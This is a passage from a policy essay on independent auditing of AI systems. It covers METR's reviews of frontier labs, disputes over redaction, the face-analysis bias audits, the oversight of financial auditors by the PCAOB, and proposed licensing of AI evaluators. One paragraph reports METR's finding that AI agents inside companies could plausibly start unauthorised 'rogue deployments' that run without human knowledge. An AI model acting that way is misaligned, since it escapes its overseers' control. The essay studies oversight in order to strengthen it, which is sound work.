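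METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A pass/fail system would have recorded METR's agreement but omitted the more useful finding that Anthropic had not justified its conclusion in the report.

Companies must not be able to use a finding of "insufficient evidence" to avoid a failure. A vendor that expects to fail would withhold its records if that finding did it less harm. The US markets regulator generally refuses annual accounts on which the auditor has disclaimed an opinion, so listed companies cannot gain by withholding evidence from their auditors. An auditing body could similarly treat a gap in the evidence that the company caused as a failure. If the evidence is insufficient only because too few people have applied for a job, the fair response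 is to collect more data.

### Full reports, public reports and corrections

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give the public a summary or a redacted version. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends a similar division. Anthropic says some information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

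*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends publishing a detailed public version of the evaluator's report at least every quarter, covering the scope, findings, evidence, uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would control the rest of the text and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions.

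The auditee also needs a chance to correct errors, since it usually knows its system better than the auditor. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, normally gives them no more than 30 days to comment on a draft and prints their written comments in the report, so readers can judge the disagreement. But a company might use the draft to negotiate the conclusion. METR guarded against this with the February risk report by publishing its original review beside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

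### METR's agreements with AI companies

METR's other work in 2026 shows how much the terms can vary, even for one evaluator. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust.

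The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response. However, any company could have left without public notice before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. The companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

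METR is unusually frank about the compromises this required. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It said it made some of these choices partly because it needed good working relationships. An auditing body could easily fix the withdrawal problem by announcing the participants at the start.

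In September 2026, METR accepted weaker terms for a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text (METR, 2026).

In a third project, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and that METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

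Readers can do little to check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa reports that METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and said readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

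Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing methods for achieving it could increase the risk that METR was measuring. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider cannot tell how much text was removed for each reason.

The assessment also does not fit neatly into the assurance levels. It lasted about eleven weeks and drew on interviews and confidential records, much like an AAL-2 audit. But METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, whereas even an AAL-1 auditor would query the system under audit.

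Still, the public learned something it could not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

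In earlier work, METR reviewed redactions that Anthropic had made to its own reports. METR (2025) found that the cuts to a report on sabotage risks were justified on balance and accurately marked. For a later sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed the cuts against four criteria. In November, however, Anthropic was redacting METR's report, and no independent party made the final decision on the cuts.

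An auditing body could borrow a remedy from US freedom-of-information law. Since *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973, agencies that withhold documents have generally had to give the court a list of them with reasons, and a judge can read the documents in private. METR's table resembles such a list, but no judge reviews it. The auditing body could appoint a referee who reads both versions of a report and can restore a passage if the company's reason for removing it is poor.

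The referee should also examine what the company left out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February risk report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### Whether publication changes conduct

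The best-known early evidence comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades*, the audit that prompted US officials to test face recognition for demographic differences, had measured how often products from three companies misjudged a person's sex from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered. They used the same 1,270 photographs of members of parliament. The largest errors were for darker-skinned women:

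| Company | In the first audit? | Error in 2017 | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

All three audited companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The timing, and the contrast with Kairos and Amazon, which were not in that audit, make it plausible that public embarrassment sped up the work. But there were only five companies, and the three audited were not chosen at random. Kairos and Amazon may also have been improving, which can't be checked because there are no 2017 figures for them. Reusing the photographs made the two years comparable, but a company could have tuned its product to similar pictures.

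Later checks were less encouraging. *Two-Face* (Jaiswal et al., 2022) found that accuracy had fallen on some tasks since an earlier audit and that bias had grown on others, such as guessing a person's age. Distorting the pictures widened the gaps between groups. The companies had apparently improved most on the measure that auditors had publicised. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the features that guess a person's sex, age and emotional state. People who object to such guesses altogether may prefer this to a low error rate.

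The face-analysis audits named the companies, ranked them on one number and identified a fault that engineers could fix with better training data. METR publishes judgements about hard questions, often without the evidence, and has avoided inviting comparisons, so its reports can't be relied on to create the same pressure.

### Deadlines, retests and buyers

Transformer argues that government testing achieves little if companies don't have to listen to the testers. An auditing body's bad findings therefore need to have consequences, whether or not journalists notice them.

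Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform whose audit is less than fully positive has one month after the audit to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If the platform rejects one, it must explain why and describe any alternative. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes a similar follow-up report from the developer, with regular progress updates, in addition to its route for taking unresolved concerns to the board.

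Deadlines for fixing faults will need to vary. In March, METR found a monitoring gap that Anthropic fixed within a day, but retraining a biased hiring tool could take months. In the meantime, the auditing body could require the vendor to tell its customers about the fault, because escalating it inside the vendor doesn't help employers who never hear of it. Those employers could then stop using the tool's score for the affected job.

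The auditor then has to test the repair, and repeated tests can mislead. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.76 and the vendor changes nothing. With 1,675 applicants in each group and a true selection rate of 30% in the first, a fresh sample will still show 0.80 or more about 19% of the time. If the vendor may try three times and keep the best result, its chance of a pass is

$$1 - 0.81^3 \approx 47\%$$

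The auditing body should limit the number of retests or combine the results of all of them. It should also require the vendor to describe what it changed.

Buyers can apply pressure that auditors cannot. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. The US government already has a similar scheme for cloud computing, FedRAMP, in which approved outside assessors test a service's security. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use the scheme, and that one of them used 90 cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorised. A purchasing rule for AI would need someone to check the purchases, and a way to suspend a contract when an audit finding expires.

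Insurers could charge more after a bad finding, or refuse cover until a retest, much as the nuclear operators' insurer considers INPO's grades. This works only if the policy covers the harm, because an insurer that owes nothing when a system fails has no reason to read its audit. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from some policies. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to approve or reject such requests quickly, and to require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit cover for AI risks.

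## Who checks the auditors

Insurers, buyers and regulators who act on an audit have to assume that the auditor did the work properly. To check this, an auditor oversight body licenses auditors, inspects their work and can remove them. Algorithm auditing does not have such a body yet. The United States has had one for financial auditing since 2002, after trying to manage without one for 25 years.

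### Self-regulation and the fall of Arthur Andersen

From 1977, the large American accounting firms inspected one another. Every three years, one firm reviewed another's procedures and a sample of its audits. A Public Oversight Board funded by the profession supervised the programme. No major firm ever failed a review. Each reviewer knew that a competitor would soon review it, which discouraged harsh verdicts.

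Arthur Andersen passed its last review in January 2002, a month after its client Enron had gone bankrupt. Enron had hidden debts in partnerships that its finance chief ran, and had to cut several years of reported profits by nearly $600 million. Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people, was almost entirely gone.

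In the same month as the conviction, WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to $3.8 billion of false accounting. Five weeks later the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. Auditors had previously checked each other, but the Act gave the job of inspecting auditors to a new body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies still hired their own auditors.

### From registration to discipline

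A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States, but one can infer little about a firm from registration alone. According to CAalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026), 863 of the 1,444 registered firms do none of the audits that the board oversees.

The PCAOB writes the auditing standards, subject to the SEC's approval, and inspects firms against them. Its *Basics of Inspections* explains that the board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. The firm has no say in which audits the inspectors choose. They read the working papers for the riskier parts of each audit and interview the people who did the work. If something seems to be missing, they tell the firm in writing, and the firm can respond. The firm later gets 30 days to challenge the draft report, and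 it can ask the SEC to review a finding before publication.

The published report describes serious faults in individual audits. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret for a year, and permanently if the firm fixes them to the board's satisfaction. This gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but the public may wait a long time to learn about those left unfixed. EY's unresolved problems from its 2020 inspection did not become public until March 2025, as Ho reported in *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row* (2025).

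The PCAOB can also fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. It brought 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and the penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

### What the deficiency rates measure

The board's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The latest results, for inspections in 2025, came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

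| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Inspectors look for audits that are likely to have problems, so their results don't show that a third of BDO's audits are bad. At EY in 2025, they picked 48 audits for their risk and 12 at random, and a specialist team chose the other four by topic, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). Based on three years of figures in the same report, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 of the 139 audits they had picked for risk, or 28%, but in only 4 of the other 48, or 8%. The combined rate of 23% therefore probably overstates how often EY's audits were deficient, though 48 audits at one firm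 are too few to say by how much.

A deficient audit also doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Across all 312 inspections at the six firms, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents the audit industry, counts one company that had to restate its accounts. That count could be too low, since the inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but not its books.

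An overseer of algorithm auditors would also face a tradeoff between catching bad audits and measuring how common they are. Choosing which audits to review by risk would catch more bad ones but give a misleading estimate of their overall rate. The overseer could do both if it also reviewed a random sample of audits and published those results separately.

### Whether inspection improves audits

A falling deficiency rate is poor evidence that inspection works, because the inspectors themselves produce that rate. Researchers have had to look for other evidence that it works.

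*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares two groups of foreign auditors whose clients sold shares in the United States. The PCAOB could inspect one group but not the other, because some governments, including China's, refused to allow inspections. The auditors who could be inspected issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began, so national differences are an unlikely explanation.

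The new public oversight of auditors reached different companies at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Using these differences in timing, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor had come under oversight. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, though they could have been mistaken.

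Some of the benefit may have come from firms leaving the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies in the years around the reform. These firms had worse inspection records than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to issue warnings. Similar departures would be harder to absorb in AI auditing, where losing a handful of firms could leave a developer with no auditor to hire.

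None of these studies measured audit quality directly, so they can't show how many bad audits were prevented. Gujarat's pollution experiment did compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels, but it also changed who chose and paid the auditors, so it can't isolate the effect of checking their work.

### The board's position in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB. The Senate removed that part, but the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, describes these events in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) and suspects that the Big Four's latest inspection results reflect a more lenient regulator.

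EY's fall from 28% to 5% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The significance test from the hiring example gives a *z* of about 3.6, and Kramer puts the odds of such a drop by chance at 1 in 6,000. A year earlier, the board had dated its reports on the four biggest firms the same day, but this time the dates stretched over nine weeks, with EY's last. That would fit a firm persuading the board or the SEC to drop findings. The board's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and one law firm told clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. Kramer admits that all this is speculation.

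There are innocent explanations too. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The four firms' combined rate of 8% is also less surprising given that it was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. That article reported better results for 2025 before the new chair took office, though after the SEC had forced out the old one. The inspectors also haven't become lenient with everyone, since they found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

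Some of the improvement is probably real, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the law keeps draft findings secret. A new overseer could avoid this problem by publishing, perhaps a year later, how many of its inspectors' findings its board removed and why.

The PCAOB's legal position is also weak. The Supreme Court's 2010 ruling lets the SEC dismiss board members at will, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can presumably dismiss the SEC's commissioners. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial if it seeks civil penalties. Accountants have used similar arguments against the PCAOB's private disciplinary hearings.

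The board is taking outside advice on how to inspect. According to the PCAOB (2026), an advisory council's papers for July and August 2026 covered, among other topics, using firms' quality control to inform inspections. One flaw in a firm's procedures can spoil hundreds of audits, so focusing more on quality control could be efficient. But if this replaced checks of individual audits, it would repeat the mistake in the PIP case, where the certifier examined a quality system and never tested the implants.

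### An inspector without accounting's standards

When the PCAOB opened, companies already kept their books in much the same way, and auditors had written standards. The board temporarily adopted those standards in 2003 and revised them later. An overseer of algorithm auditors would have little to adopt. Kalkar and colleagues say there are not yet standards or institutions for establishing whether an evaluator's methods are valid. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued in August 2026 that it was premature for California to create its own framework for IVOs.

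But much of what the PCAOB checks has little to do with accounting. Its 2025 report on EY lists failures to keep documents properly and apparent breaches of independence rules involving financial ties, employment and non-audit services for clients. An inspector could already check an AI auditor for all of these. Kalkar and colleagues want oversight to start with what an overseer can already verify, such as expertise and quality management, and to add requirements as researchers validate methods. Until then, an auditor would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question.

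An inspector reviewing a hiring audit might check the file for the contract, the version of the tool, the raw results, any tests the auditor abandoned and a list of the vendor's payments to the auditor. The inspector could then recalculate the impact ratio. For an audit of a frontier model's safeguards, the inspector could establish that the auditor ran the tests it described and disclosed what it had not seen, but whether those were the right tests would remain a matter of opinion. The inspection report should keep these two judgements separate, because otherwise an auditor with good records and a useless method will appear to have official approval.

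Kalkar and colleagues propose that the overseer examine some audits at random, some because the stakes are high and some because of credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections or find it materially deficient. An auditor whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the analysis at its own expense, and serious or repeated failures would stop it from taking new work.

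Random checks alone would need to be fairly frequent. If an auditor does 40 hiring audits a year, four of them unsound, and the overseer inspects five at random, the chance that it picks at least one of the four is

$$1 - \frac{36 \times 35 \times 34 \times 33 \times 32}{40 \times 39 \times 38 \times 37 \times 36} \approx 43\%$$

The chance rises to about 81% if the same behaviour continues for three years. There are so few audits of frontier models that the overseer could inspect every one.

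### Licensing and removal in California and Congress

California's SB 813 and the federal FRONTIER Act would both put a government official in charge of IVOs, but they treat removal very differently.

| | SB 813 (law) | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits IVOs | California's Government Operations Agency | An under secretary at the US Department of Commerce |
| Removal | The agency decides, under procedures it has yet to write | The under secretary must revoke the licence after any of six findings |
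| Repeat of an IVO's work | Not mentioned | The under secretary can order a new assessment to reproduce the findings |
| Lawsuits against IVOs | Ordinary law | Immunity with one narrow exception |

In California, the agency's procedures must take account of several problems, including conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, according to the text at GovBuddy. The law does not require the agency to remove anyone. An auditor that lost the title would not necessarily go out of business, since no company has to hire an IVO. Early versions of SB 813 were stricter in one respect, because the attorney general would have appointed assessors for three-year terms, after which they would have had to reapply. Those versions would also have let developers use a certificate to claim a presumption of reasonable care in court. The legislature dropped both provisions.

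The separate auditor registry under AB 1405 may be the stronger tool, because from 2029 it will be illegal to perform certain audits without registering. The registry needs funding to do more than list auditors. In 2025, the state senate's appropriations committee estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is about 36 times the higher figure.

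The FRONTIER Act's list of findings includes false or abandoned plans, lost independence and obsolete methods. The most unusual finding is that a model the IVO verified fails to meet the bill's standard for managing catastrophic risk. The IVO then loses its licence unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives the IVO a direct stake in being right, but also a reason to protect itself by recommending a remedy for every conceivable problem, which would make the important problems harder to notice.

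Compulsory revocation may also be less strict in practice. If only three IVOs have licences, an under secretary may avoid making a finding that would remove one of them. A scale of penalties, starting with a pause in new work, would be easier to use.

The bill has a larger gap below the top tier. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires a licence only for IVOs that assess "very large" developers. An auditor who checks whether a merely "large" developer has followed its own safety framework needs "demonstrated competence" but no licence, so the under secretary would have no licence to revoke.

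### Immunity and negligent audits

Lawsuits are another check on auditors, and they do not depend on a regulator's willingness to act. Investors in a new share issue can sue the auditor for negligence, although most other claims under US securities law require proof of intent or recklessness. An auditor may pay little even when investors recover a large sum. Enron's investors recovered about $7.2 billion, mostly from banks, and its auditor, Andersen, contributed $72.5 million of it.

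The FRONTIER Act would remove this check almost entirely. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, however careless the assessment, except for death or serious injury caused by "willful misconduct". A business that lost its premises could not sue even over deliberate wrongdoing, because the exception does not cover property. Victims who could sue would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not demand documents until the IVO had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that had followed the official rules would automatically be protected.

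There is a case for giving evaluators some protection from liability. No small evaluator could pay for a catastrophe on the scale the bill covers, or buy insurance against it. An evaluator cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of larger damages deters little more and may scare off good auditors. Courts also judge negligence by what a competent professional would have done, and AI auditors have not yet agreed on what that is.

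These arguments justify shielding honest mistakes, but they don't extend to an IVO that invents its results or never runs the tests. Germany has a more careful rule for financial auditors, which caps what the auditor of a listed company owes for ordinary negligence at €16 million and lifts the cap for gross negligence. A similar rule for IVOs, with compulsory insurance up to the cap, would provide victims with some compensation and give insurers a reason to watch auditors' work. Congress could also set an expiry date for the immunity, so that it has to reconsider once the profession has standards. Auditors of hiring tools need no special protection, since the damages are usually small enough to insure.

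### Capture of the overseer

Auditors can capture an overseer by hiring its staff. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG recruited people from the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG staff then reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle with the SEC. It would help to make inspectors wait before joining an auditor and to choose which audits to inspect at the last moment. An auditor of AI systems could also lodge a cryptographic fingerprint of its audit file on the day it signs the report, so that any later change would show.

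The board itself needs protection too. Sarbanes-Oxley requires that exactly two of the PCAOB's five members be people who have been certified accountants. A comparable limit for an AI overseer should count former staff of AI developers as well as former auditors, because the two groups overlap.

Auditees can more easily influence audits by helping to shape the rules. SB 813 requires the working groups that advise on standards to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults consumer, labour and civil society organisations only "as appropriate". The engineers know things that nobody else does, but they will be helping to decide how auditors judge their employers. Guaranteed seats for people affected by ordinary systems would balance the engineers' influence, and publishing every proposal would show who had asked for what.

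Politicians are the hardest group to keep out of an auditing body, even one outside government. The PCAOB is formally a private non-profit with its own levy, but a hostile SEC still replaced nearly the whole board because it controlled both the appointments and the budget. Dividing those powers would make a takeover slower and more visible.

The FRONTIER Act adds an outside observer, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and would report every year on whether IVOs are independent of the AI industry. The bill does not require the office to examine the under secretary's independence. Congress could extend the report to licensing decisions, especially any that went against the advice of the bill's expert panels.
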